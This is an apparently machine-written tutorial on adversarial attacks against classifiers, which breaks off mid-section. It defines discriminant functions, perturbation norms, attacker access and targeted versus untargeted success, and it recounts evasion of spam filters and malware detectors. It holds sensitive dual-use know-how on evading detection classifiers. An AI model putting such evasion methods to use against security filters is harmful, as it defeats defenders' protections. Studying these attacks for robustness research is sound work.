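# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on classifiers: formal definitions and the role of discriminant functions

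## What does a classifier compute, and what is a discriminant function?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a kind of animal or an email to "spam" or "not spam". It usually does this by scoring every class and choosing the one with the highest score. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier answer wrongly. It works by shifting those scores, so an exact account of attacks has to start with them.

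A classifier takes as input a list of numbers, x, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a grey-scale image. It has K *discriminant functions*, g_1 to g_K, one for each class. The function g_c gives x a score for class c, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. In *Bayesian decision theory*, a chapter of their pattern recognition textbook, Duda, Hart and Stork write this rule as an inequality: x goes to class c if g_c(x) > g_j(x) for every other class j. The rule divides the space of possible inputs into decision regions, one for each class. On the boundaries between regions, two or more classes tie for the highest score.

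Authors treat ties differently. In *Linear Discriminant Functions*, a later chapter of the same book, Duda, Hart and Stork assign no class to a tied input. Chan (2020), in *Adversarial Attack*, a lecture for a machine-learning course at Purdue University, writes the rule with ≥, so a tied input belongs to every class that shares the top score. The difference hardly matters in ordinary use, because exact ties are rare, but Chan's version is more convenient for attacks. With a strict inequality, an input that has just crossed a boundary could always move a little closer to it and still count as having crossed, so there would be no smallest successful change.

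*Single-layer Networks*, a chapter of Bishop and Bishop's deep learning textbook (2024), uses "discriminant" for the whole function that takes an input to a class, whereas Duda, Hart and Stork use it for the score of a single class. With only two classes, many authors replace the two scores with their difference, g(x) = g_1(x) − g_2(x), which is positive for class 1 and negative for class 2.

### An example with three classes

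Let each input consist of two numbers, (a, b), and let the three scores be

g_1 = 0
g_2 = 3a − 3
g_3 = a + b − 3

At the input x0 = (0, 0) the scores are 0, −3 and −3, so the classifier outputs class 1. Classes 2 and 3 tie for second place, which does not affect the output.

With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis, class 1 occupies the lower left, where a is at most 1 and a + b is at most 3. Class 2 occupies the lower right, where a is at least 1 and b is at most 2a. Class 3 occupies the top, where a + b is at least 3 and b is at least 2a. The three regions meet at (1, 2), where every score is 0. From that point, the boundary between classes 1 and 2 runs straight down, the boundary between classes 1 and 3 runs up and to the left, and the boundary between classes 2 and 3 runs up and to the right.

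Each boundary is only part of the line where two classes have equal scores, because a third class scores higher on the rest. For example, classes 1 and 3 have equal scores all along the line a + b = 3. At (1.5, 1.5) both score 0, but class 2 scores 1.5, so the classifier outputs class 2 on both sides of the line near that point.

A score that is always 0 may look like a cheat. It costs no generality, because many different sets of scores give the same classifier. Duda, Hart and Stork note in *Bayesian decision theory* that one can multiply all the scores by the same positive constant, add the same constant to all of them, or pass them all through the same increasing function, and every input keeps its class. The amount added can even differ from input to input, provided that every class gets the same amount. Subtracting g_1(x) from all the scores therefore turns any classifier into an equivalent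 one in which class 1 always scores 0. (An attack that uses the scores as a guide may still behave differently after such a change.)

### Where the scores come from

One natural choice of discriminant function is the posterior probability of each class, which is the probability of that class given the input. Bishop and Bishop show that choosing the class with the largest posterior minimizes the expected number of errors.

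A simpler choice is a linear score, g_c(x) = w_c · x + w_c0, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A linear score can lead to the same decisions as the posterior. If the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud with the same spread for every class, taking the logarithm of the posterior and dropping the terms that all classes share leaves a linear score. If the classes are also equally common, the classifier picks the class whose average input is nearest to x.

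A neural network computes its scores through many layers, and the scores that come out of the last layer are its *logits*. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as the inputs to the softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(g_c) / (exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K))

In the three-class example, the softmax turns the scores 0, −3 and −3 into about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. It never changes the order of the classes, so the logits and the softmax outputs are equally good discriminant functions for deciding the class. The formula does not guarantee that the outputs, which users commonly read as probabilities, are the true posteriors; that depends on how well training has gone.

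Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, use similarities as class scores. As Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) explain in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, CLIP converts the image and a short text for each class ("This is a photo of" followed by the class name) into vectors, then picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The original CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes the result as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The classifier is linear in the image vector but not in the pixels, because a deep network computes the image vector from the pixels.

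### The linear machine and its rivals

A classifier that gives every class a linear score and picks the highest, like the three-class example, is a *linear machine*. The boundary between classes i and j lies where g_i(x) = g_j(x), which rearranges to (w_i − w_j) · x + (w_i0 − w_j0) = 0. This is the equation of a hyperplane, which is a line when inputs have two numbers, a plane when they have three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The equation depends on the two weight vectors only through their difference.

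Another way to build a classifier for many classes out of linear functions is one-against-rest, which uses a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class ("class 2 or not?"). Suppose that in the example a positive g_2 means "yes" for class 2, a positive g_3 means "yes" for class 3, and class 1 is the output when both answers are "no". At (2, 2) the scores are g_2 = 3 and g_3 = 1, so both answers are "yes" and the scheme cannot choose between them. The linear machine avoids this problem by comparing the two scores, and it outputs class 2. In practice, users of one-against-rest often do the same. MLweb's *One-versus-all decomposition method* requires each yes-or-no classifier to produce a score and then picks the class with the highest, which makes the scheme a set of discriminant functions followed by "take the highest".

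One can also train a separate function for every pair of classes and count each result as a vote. Highleyman (2017) recalls an early Bell Labs machine of this kind for reading hand-printed digits, which needed 45 hyperplanes, one for each pair of digits. It identified 73% of the test samples correctly, and Bell Labs concluded that linear functions did not suit the task and ended the project. Pairwise results can also contradict one another. If class 1 beats class 2, class 2 beats class 3, and class 3 beats class 1, each class has one vote. A linear machine cannot produce such a cycle because all its comparisons use the same K numbers, and if g_1 > g_2 and g_2 > g_3, then g_1 > g_3.

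Duda, Hart and Stork (2001), in *Pattern Classification*, draw both schemes for a four-class problem, and each drawing contains regions with no definite class. This matters for defining attacks because the statement "the input is now in class t" has no clear meaning for inputs in those regions. In a linear machine, every input has a highest score, and the only ambiguous cases are exact ties, which the ≥ convention settles.

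Linear machines are also easy to analyse because their decision regions are convex, which means the straight segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. Bishop and Bishop give a short proof. Let u and v be two inputs in the region of class k, and let z = λu + (1 − λ)v be a point on the segment between them, with λ between 0 and 1.

1. Because the scores are linear, g_c(z) = λg_c(u) + (1 − λ)g_c(v) for every class c.
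2. Because u and v are in the region of class k, g_k(u) ≥ g_j(u) and g_k(v) ≥ g_j(v) for every other class j.
3. Weighting these two inequalities by λ and 1 − λ and adding them gives g_k(z) ≥ g_j(z), so z is in the region too.

Duda, Hart and Stork remark in *Linear Discriminant Functions* that requiring convex regions surely limits a classifier's flexibility and accuracy, and that linear machines suit classes whose inputs form a single cluster. Curved scores remove this restriction. The same chapter gives the example of the two-class score 2x² + x − 1, where the input is a single number x. The score is positive when x is below −1 or above 0.5, so the region of class 1 has two separate pieces with class 2 between them. The scores of a neural network curve in far more complicated ways, so Step 1 of the proof fails and the regions need not be convex or even connected. Step 1 still holds if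 u and v are lists of values entering the network's last layer, which is normally linear, but an attacker usually controls the pixels and cannot set those values directly.

### Measuring a change to the input

If r is the change to an input x0, the changed input is x = x0 + r. The literature contains four main measures of the size of r, and they give four different values for the vector r = (3, −4, 0).

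| Measure | How to compute it | Value for (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count the entries that are not zero | 2 |
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute values | 7 |
| ℓ2 | take the square root of the sum of squares | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest absolute value | 4 |

The ℓ2 measure is straight-line distance. ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling r leaves the count unchanged, but most authors call it one. Chan recommends ℓ0 for limiting the number of pixels an attack may change, and describes ℓ1 as its convex substitute, which is easier to optimise. A limit on ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel, each by no more than a fixed amount. In one test, Fu and colleagues set that amount at 1/255 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image.

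A limit under one measure does not convert easily into a limit under another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.004, an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 and an ℓ1 size of about 590. If an attacker concentrated a change of the same ℓ2 size in a handful of pixels, anyone could see it. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such measure perfectly matches human perception, and they use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ largely because earlier work did.

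### Gradients and access

The gradient of a score with respect to the input, written ∇g_c(x), is a list with one entry per input value. Each entry gives the rate at which the score rises when that value increases and the others stay put. For a linear score the gradient is the weight vector, whatever the input: in the three-class example ∇g_2 is (3, 0) and ∇g_3 is (1, 1), while ∇g_1 is (0, 0). For a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and the estimate

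g_c(x + r) ≈ g_c(x) + ∇g_c(x) · r

is reliable only for small r. Training a network also relies on gradients, but there the input stays fixed and the weights move. An attack keeps the weights fixed and moves the input. Lecture notes from Northeastern University remark on how closely the two resemble each other, since gradient descent, the usual training method, also finds adversarial examples.

Whether an attacker can compute these gradients depends on access. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST says it is mainly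 used to test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and argue that this is not far-fetched, because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the result against the original.

Black-box attacks can be score-based or decision-based, and they differ greatly in how much the attacker can learn about the discriminant functions. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the scores or the softmax outputs, whose logarithms differ by the same amounts as the scores. Either is enough to estimate a gradient. In the example, moving from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0) raises g_2 from −3 to −2.97, and dividing the rise by the step gives 3, the first entry of ∇g_2. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final class. Every input close to (0, 0) then returns "class 1", so the attacker can't tell which direction to move.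 Such attacks therefore typically search along a decision boundary, where the output changes. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

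## What is an adversarial attack, and what can it aim for?

An adversarial attack is a rule for changing inputs, whatever access the attacker has. Chan defines it as a mapping A from inputs to inputs. Given an original input x0 and a target class t, A is an attack if the classifier misclassifies A(x0) as t. The mapping may be a short formula or a program that runs a long search.

Chan also defines a special case, the additive attack, in which the changed input is x = x0 + r. For a single input this is no restriction, because any x can be written this way by setting r = x − x0. The general definition is useful when one mapping must work on many inputs, or when the attacker can make only certain kinds of changes, such as rotating a picture.

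Chan fixes x0 and t before introducing A, so each new target needs a new mapping. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) instead make the target an argument in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, their paper on IBM's open-source Python library. They write a targeted attack as ψ(x, t) and an untargeted attack as ρ(x). Both mappings return the perturbation, so the changed input in a targeted attack is x0 + ψ(x0, t), whereas in Chan's notation it is A(x0). ψ and ρ may also be random, so two runs on the same input can return different perturbations.

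### What the bare definition leaves out

Suppose an attacker stores one photograph of a cat and lets A return it for every input x0. If the classifier recognises the cat, its output for A(x0) is always "cat", so A looks like a successful attack on every picture of a dog, a car or a face. In the three-class example, a mapping that always returns (3, 0) similarly always produces class 2, because the scores at that point are 0, 6 and 0. Requiring the attack to be additive does not rule this out, since r = (3, 0) − x0 gives the same result.

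One could argue that the classifier has made no mistake, because the photograph does show a cat, but that depends on which label its answer is compared with. Most authors exclude the case more simply, by requiring x to be close to x0. Nicolae and colleagues require a perturbation with a small norm. With an ℓ2 budget of η = 1, an attacker who starts from (0, 0) can no longer reach (3, 0) and can only just reach class 2, at (1, 0). Carlini and Wagner treat closeness as part of the meaning of "adversarial example". They exclude hidden voice commands, which a speech recogniser takes for speech but a person does not, because these sounds do not resemble the original input.

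The changed input must also be a possible input. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, for example, an image cannot contain a value of 1.3. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) includes this constraint in the search by requiring every entry of x0 + r to lie between 0 and 1. Nicolae and colleagues describe a common shortcut of finding the perturbation first and then clipping the result, which replaces any value outside the limits with the nearest allowed one.

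Clipping an input to its valid range can undo an attack. Suppose a and b in the example must lie between 0 and 1. The point of class 3 nearest to (0, 0) is (1, 2), which clips to (1, 1), where the scores are 0, 0 and −1, so class 3 has the lowest score. No valid input belongs to class 3, because a + b can't exceed 2. An attacker who searches only within the limits from the start may discover this, but one who clips at the end learns only that one attempt failed.

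*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, gives each entry of the input its own lower and upper bound. Setting both bounds to the original value keeps that entry fixed, so an attacker can change only an object in an image and leave the background alone. Some malware detectors take counts of particular program instructions as input. The attacker can only raise these counts, because adding instructions that never run is easy, but deleting the ones that do the damage would stop the malware from working.

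### Changes that are not small additions

Some attacks fit the mapping definition much better than the additive one. A universal perturbation is a single r that the attacker adds to every input, so A(x) = x + r for all x. One input and its changed version are not enough to show that a perturbation is universal. In the example, r = (2, 0) moves (0, 0) to (2, 0) and (−0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1), both in class 2, but it moves (−3, 0) to (−1, 0), which is still in class 1. The natural measure of such an attack is the share of inputs on which it works.

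A patch attack overwrites only the pixels in one region with a fixed pattern. One of Chan's examples is a sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster". The change is small in ℓ0 if the patch covers few pixels, but it can be as large as the pixel range allows in ℓ∞, and anyone looking at the picture can see it. The image stays "close" to the original in the sense that the rest of the scene is unchanged and a viewer still recognises the original object.

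If an attacker rotates a photograph by a few degrees, a viewer sees the same scene, but the pixel values move, so along sharp edges some dark pixels become bright and some bright ones dark. The difference r = A(x0) − x0 can then be large by all four measures of size. A limit on the angle therefore describes the allowed changes far better than a limit on a norm. A norm is similarly unsuitable for recolouring, where one function changes every red pixel in the same way. The Toolbox includes universal, patch and spatial attacks, although its general definition describes a perturbation with a small norm.

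In each of these cases, A(x0) must belong to a set of allowed inputs that depends on x0. For example, the set may contain all inputs within distance η of x0, or all rotations of x0 by at most five degrees.

### Which label counts as the original one?

Whether a classifier's answer to a changed input is wrong depends on which answer counts as right, and there are three candidates. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found all three in the literature and named the resulting definitions in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*.

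| Definition | The attack succeeds if the output for x differs from |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's own output for x0 |
| Corrupted instance | the true class of x0 |
| Error region | the true class of x |

Nicolae and colleagues check whether the classifier's prediction changes, while Carlini and Wagner check whether the output differs from the correct label of the original input. In practice, the label in the data set has to be used as the true class of x0, and the person who supplied it may have made a mistake.

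The three definitions agree when two conditions hold. If the classifier labels x0 correctly, its output for x0 is the true class, so prediction change and corrupted instance are the same test. If the change to x0 does not alter its true class, corrupted instance and error region are the same test. Both conditions are reasonable for a correctly classified photograph and a change too small to see.

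They do not hold in general, as Diochnos and colleagues show with a perfect classifier. Suppose the three regions in the example are the true classes, so the classifier never errs. Moving (0, 0) to (1.5, 0) changes its output from class 1 to class 2. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a successful attack, although each output is correct. Under the error-region definition, no attack on a perfect classifier can succeed. This definition also excludes the stored cat photograph, without needing a limit on distance, because "cat" is the correct answer for the picture the classifier receives.

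An attacker can also cause an error by modifying an input so that its true answer changes but the classifier's output does not. Diochnos and colleagues study this with strings of bits, where the true answer is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true answer depends on 4 bits, but the classifier has learned an overcautious rule that requires those 4 and 96 others to all be 1. In a random string, about half of these 100 bits are 0, so by the paper's formula an attacker needs about 50 flips on average to change the output. The classifier therefore looks robust when robustness is measured by prediction change. But about two flips are usually enough to set the 4 relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". The paper's general upper bound on the average distance to an error is 5 flips in this case.

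Few people would call that second event an attack, since the attacker has changed the input's true class from "no" to "yes" and the classifier still outputs "no". A stricter definition, which Diochnos and colleagues mention but do not study, requires the output to differ from the true classes of both x0 and x. It excludes both the cat photograph and the second event.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. Classifiers can still be vulnerable under this definition. For inputs that are random strings of 10,000 bits, they show that an attacker who may flip about 117 bits can raise the error rate of any classifier from 1% to 50%, whatever the task. They do not extend the result to images, which are not random bit strings. Such a result shows that successful inputs exist, but finding them may take an attacker too long to be practical.

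The error-region definition is hard to use on images because nobody knows the true class of a new image until a person has looked at it. Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions can serve as approximations when the true class of x is unavailable. Besides excluding stored pictures, the limit on distance therefore keeps x similar enough to x0 for the old label to remain true. If the limit is so loose that an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, some of the "errors" that an evaluator counts will be correct answers.

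Under the corrupted-instance definition, an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a success with no change at all. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, an attack of size 0 succeeds on a fifth of the inputs. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to move a misclassified input into another class, which may be the correct one. Szegedy and colleagues avoid both problems by describing adversarial examples as changes to correctly classified images. The classifier's output for such an image is the true class, so the single symbol y can stand for both.

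### Targeted and untargeted success

An attack is *untargeted* if any output other than y counts as success. It is *targeted* if only one class t, different from y and chosen by the attacker beforehand, counts as success. Someone who alters a picture until the output is wrong, and then calls the resulting class the target, has run an untargeted attack.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, put both goals into one formula with a set T of acceptable labels:

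minimise the distance between x0 and x, subject to C(x) ∈ T and x ∈ [0, 1]^d

C(x) is the class that the classifier outputs, and d is the number of entries in the input. For a targeted attack, T contains only t. For an untargeted attack, T contains the K − 1 classes other than y. With two classes these sets are identical, so targeted and untargeted attacks differ only when K is at least 3.

Under the ≥ convention, a tied input belongs to several classes, so C(x) ∈ T has to mean that at least one of the top-scoring classes is in T. A targeted attack therefore succeeds as soon as t ties for the highest score, which can be written as an inequality between scores. The set T also stays fixed as the attack changes x. This works for the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because y is set before the attack begins. Under the error-region definition, the forbidden label is the true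 class of x, which may change as x changes, so no fixed set T can express this goal.

### Every untargeted success is a success for some target

The *target set* of class t contains all inputs at which t scores at least as high as every other class. The untargeted success set contains all inputs at which some other class scores at least as high as y. This set is the union of the target sets of all classes other than y.

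1. Let x be in the target set of some t other than y. Then g_t(x) ≥ g_y(x), so x is in the untargeted success set.
2. Let x be in the untargeted success set, and let t be the highest-scoring class at x when y is left out. Some class other than y scores at least as high as y, and t scores at least as high as that class, so g_t(x) ≥ g_y(x). By the choice of t, g_t(x) ≥ g_j(x) for every remaining class j too. So x is in the target set of t.

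The argument holds whatever form the score functions take, so it covers neural networks as well as linear machines. But it requires the classifier to choose the class with the highest score. It fails for a one-against-rest scheme that leaves some inputs without a class, because an attacker could push x out of class y and into a region that belongs to no target class.

The result about sets gives a result about sizes. Let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the target set of t, counted as infinite if no allowed input reaches it, and let d_any be the size of the smallest untargeted one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so d_any is at most d_t for every t. And the smallest untargeted perturbation lands in the target set of some class, so d_any is at least as large as d_t for that class. Hence

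d_any = the smallest d_t over all classes t other than y

whatever measure of size one uses. In the example, with ℓ2, the nearest point of class 2 to (0, 0) is (1, 0), at distance 1, and the nearest point of class 3 is (1, 2), at distance √5, or about 2.24. The smallest untargeted perturbation therefore has size 1 and leads to class 2.

Carlini and Wagner rely on this equivalence when they leave untargeted attacks out of their study. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. The equation holds for true minima, but it is seldom possible to tell whether an attack on a neural network has found one. On a task with 1,000 classes, an attacker can run one untargeted search or 999 targeted ones. Any of these searches may miss its minimum, but running 999 gives more chances of a good result.

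The equation also limits what we can conclude from a failed attack. If no untargeted attack can succeed within a given budget, no targeted attack can either. But ruling out untargeted attacks requires ruling out every target. For example, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, class 3 is out of reach from (0, 0), but class 2 is only half that distance away.

### Choosing a target

Because d_t varies from class to class, a figure for targeted attacks means little without the rule for choosing t. Carlini and Wagner use three rules. In the average case, they pick t uniformly at random from the incorrect labels. In the best case (for the attacker), they attack every incorrect class and report the easiest, and in the worst case they report the hardest. If every search found a true minimum, the best case would equal the untargeted attack.

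Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are many. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner instead sampled 100 random targets per image. A sample can miss the easiest and hardest of the 999 possible targets, which makes the best case look harder and the worst case look easier than they are. A sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including the easiest target.

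Another common rule is to target the least likely class, the one with the lowest score at x0. This requires computing the scores only once and tends to produce a drastic error, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane rather than as a similar breed. But the least likely class is not always the hardest to reach. In the example, classes 2 and 3 tie for the lowest score at (0, 0), yet class 3 is more than twice as far away. The score at x0 shows how far behind a class is, but not how fast its score rises as the input moves or which other classes' scores rise with it.

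Some authors fix the target for illustration. Carlini and Wagner show handwritten digits that the classifier mistakes for the next digit up, with 9 mistaken for 0. Szegedy and colleagues show varied pictures that AlexNet, a prominent image classifier of the time, all labels "ostrich". These pictures clearly demonstrate control over the output, but the average difficulty of attacks aimed only at "ostrich" would reflect the peculiarities of that class.

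### Goals in between

The set T can also contain several wrong labels but not all of them. For example, an attacker who wants a car's classifier to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign may not care which limit it chooses, so T would contain all the speed-limit classes. As before, the success set is the union of the target sets of the classes in T, and the smallest perturbation is the smallest d_t among them. Adding labels to T can make the attack easier but never harder. An attack on a group of labels is therefore at least as hard as the untargeted attack and at most as hard as an attack on any single label in the group.

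Goals that concern the top k labels do not fit the formula, because they depend on the ranking of the scores and C(x) is a single class. These goals matter for systems that show users several suggestions, and for image classifiers whose developers count an answer as correct if the right class is among the top five. An untargeted top-k attack must push y out of the first k places, so at least k other classes must score at least as high as y. A targeted top-k attack must bring t into the first k places, so fewer than k classes may score strictly higher than t. An attacker might also want k particular classes in a particular order.

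Raising k makes the untargeted goal harder and the targeted goal easier. With k = 2 in the example, pushing class 1 out of the first two places requires both a ≥ 1 and a + b ≥ 3. The nearest such point to (0, 0) is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of about 2.12 instead of 1. The attacker doesn't need to do anything to bring class 3 into the first two places, because it already ties for second place at (0, 0).

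### Where the formulation and its names came from

Biggio and Roli trace work on these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. The idea was to start with the words to which the filter gave the largest weights. Such a filter has only two classes, so an email can be misclassified in only one way, and there was no need to distinguish targeted from untargeted attacks.

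The word "targeted" originally had a different meaning in this field. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. The fuller version, in *The security of machine learning* (2010), has three axes: whether the attacker influences the training data, whether the attacker wants to get harmful inputs through or have harmless ones blocked, and how specific the attack is. A targeted attack concerns a particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of inputs. For example, a spammer's attack is targeted if it disguises one chosen message and indiscriminate if getting any message through will do. Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes and left extending the analysis to more classes for later work.

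The optimisation problems now in use date from 2013, when two groups reached them from different starting points. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented theirs in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), using the detection of malicious PDF files as their test case. An earlier detector had seemed remarkably safe. Biggio and Roli recount that its designers, Šrndić and Laskov, could get only 0.025% of malicious examples past a non-linear classifier, and credited the non-linearity. Their attack had suited linear classifiers but was too simple for this one. Šrndić and Laskov then co-authored the 2013 paper, which showed that following the gradient of the discriminant function defeats non-linear classifiers too.

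Biggio and colleagues use a single discriminant function g, which is negative for legitimate files. The attacker starts from a malicious file x0 and solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x0) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance suited to the application and d_max plays the part of the budget η. They considered letting the attacker stop just past the boundary and decided against it, because a defender could defeat such an attack by slightly shifting the threshold. They also noticed that the search can drift into regions where there are hardly any real files and the value of g means little. To counter this they added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, which is a requirement of closeness to the desired class and not to x0.

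Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label:

minimise ‖r‖ in ℓ2, subject to C(x0 + r) = t and x0 + r ∈ [0, 1]^d

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see large changes to the background or the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. They coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. Choosing r deliberately made it much more effective than random noise on handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable left the classifier right about half of the time, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

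Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that minimal perturbations suit a study of how sensitive a network is, but that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the whole budget to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Their argument is strongest when the attacker has only an approximate copy of the classifier or the defender can adjust the threshold, because an example that barely crosses the boundary may then fail. If the classifier is fixed and the attacker knows it fully, the size of the smallest successful perturbation is enough to tell whether an attack is possible within any budget η, since one is possible exactly when that size is at most η.

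By 2017, "targeted" had an older and a newer meaning that conflicted. To separate them, Biggio and Roli kept "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the choice of inputs and introduced "error-specific" and "error-generic" for the choice of wrong class. Most later authors have instead used "targeted" and "untargeted" for the choice of wrong class.

| What the attacker decides | Barreno and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Usual terms today |
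|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to attack | targeted or indiscriminate | targeted or indiscriminate | no settled pair |
| Which wrong class to obtain | does not arise with two classes | error-specific or error-generic | targeted or untargeted |

Whether to attack a particular input and whether to aim for a particular wrong class are independent decisions. An attacker may want one particular photograph to be classified as anyone other than its subject, which is targeted in the sense of Barreno and colleagues but untargeted in today's sense. The noun "target" also varies in meaning. Biggio and colleagues use it for the malicious file that the attacker wants to change, while Carlini and Wagner use "target model" for the classifier under attack. An online textbook from eCampusOntario defines a targeted attack as one that focuses on a particular case, such as getting a filter to mark normal email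 as spam, while eCampusOntario's *Chapter Summary* defines it as forcing a specific wrong class.

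## How does reaching a target class become an inequality constraint?

An attacker who wants class t needs an input for which the classifier outputs t. Carlini and Wagner note that existing optimisation methods struggle with this requirement in its raw form. A label gives no sign of whether a small change to the input has helped, but the scores behind it do, and one can restate the requirement in terms of them. Chan does this for a linear machine, but no step depends on the scores being linear:

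1. The classifier outputs t if g_t(x) ≥ g_j(x) for every other class j.
2. Moving g_t(x) to the other side gives K − 1 inequalities, g_j(x) − g_t(x) ≤ 0, one for each rival j.
3. All K − 1 differences are at most 0 exactly when the largest of them is.
4. Every difference subtracts the same g_t(x), so the largest belongs to the rival with the highest score.

This leaves a single condition, v_t(x) ≤ 0, where

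v_t(x) = max{g_j(x) : j ≠ t} − g_t(x)

is the *score gap* of class t. A positive gap is the amount by which t trails the leader, a negative gap is the amount by which t leads, and a gap of 0 means that t ties for first place.

For class 3 in the three-class example, the two inequalities are

g_1 − g_3 = 3 − a − b ≤ 0
g_2 − g_3 = 2a − b ≤ 0

and v_3 is the larger of the two left-hand sides. At (0, 0) they are 3 and 0, so class 3 trails by 3. At (0, 4) they are −1 and −4, so class 3 wins by 1.

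The logits and the logarithms of the softmax outputs give the same gap, while the softmax outputs themselves give a different number with the same sign. At (0, 0), for example, v_3 is 3 when computed from the logits and about 0.86 from the softmax outputs.

The target set depends only on the classifier, not on x0 or the budget. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses the same inequalities without an attacker, to group the vectors in a language model's last layer by the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model ranks as most likely to come next. An attacker starts from the original input x0 and looks for the smallest r such that v_t(x0 + r) ≤ 0 and x0 + r is a valid input.

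### Why one fixed rival is not enough

Chan warns that the strongest rival depends on x. Comparing t only with the strongest rival at x0 can therefore give the wrong gap at other points. In the example, the strongest rival of class 3 is class 1 where a is below 1 and class 2 where a is above 1.

Suppose an attacker starts from the input (0, 0), targets class 3 and fixes class 1 as the rival. The condition reduces to a + b ≥ 3, and the nearest point that satisfies it is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of about 2.12. Classes 1 and 3 tie there, but class 2 scores higher than both. If the attacker fixes class 2 as the rival instead, the condition is b ≥ 2a, which already holds at (0, 0), so the attack would stop without changing the input.

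Dropping inequalities can only enlarge the set, so the distance the attacker finds may be too small but is never too large. The distance is correct if the point the attacker finds also satisfies the dropped inequalities. For example, an attacker who aims for class 2 and considers only class 1 arrives at (1, 0), where class 3's score of −2 is too low to violate the dropped inequality.

Sometimes another class scores at least as high as the two tied classes everywhere on their pairwise boundary. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) treats the weight vectors of a linear output layer as the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat sides. If the scores have no constant terms, a group of classes can tie for first place with all others strictly behind only if their corners form a face of the polytope. For example, if four classes have the scores a, b, −a and −b, their weight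 vectors are the corners of a square, and no edge joins the corners for classes 1 and 3. An attacker who starts in class 1, at (a, b) = (2, 1), and looks for the nearest point where class 3 scores as high as class 1 will find (0, 1), where class 2 has the highest score.

The same confusion between outscoring the original class and having the highest score can enter an attack's objective. In *L3.2 Adversarial Attacks*, a lecture for Umeå University, Gu (2023) proposes minimising g_y(x) − g_t(x) within a budget. With y = 1, t = 3 and an ℓ2 budget, this moves the input from (0, 0) along the diagonal to a point (s, s), where the scores are 0, 3s − 3 and 2s − 3. Class 3 overtakes class 1 at s = 1.5, but class 2 scores higher than class 3 for every positive s. The attack therefore never produces class 3, whatever the budget, although the nearest point of class 3 is only 2.24 away.

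Gu also gives a version that adds the scores of all classes other than t and subtracts the score of t. A sum cannot replace the maximum, because one rival's low score can cancel another's high one. At (0, 0) the total for class 3 is 0 − 3 + 3 = 0, which looks like a tie even though class 3 trails by 3. Adding 1 to all three scores also raises the total by 1, although it changes no output.

Other conditions are too strict. One function that Carlini and Wagner compare reaches zero when the softmax output for t is at least 0.5. This guarantees that the classifier chooses t, but with three or more classes it can also choose t when that output is below 0.5. At (1, 2.1) the scores are 0, 0 and 0.1, so the classifier chooses class 3 with a softmax output of about 0.36. An attack targeting class 3 that requires 0.5 would count this input as a failure.

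### The untargeted condition

For an untargeted attack to succeed, at least one rival must score at least as high as the original class y. Some rival does so exactly when the highest-scoring rival does, which gives the condition

v_y(x) ≥ 0

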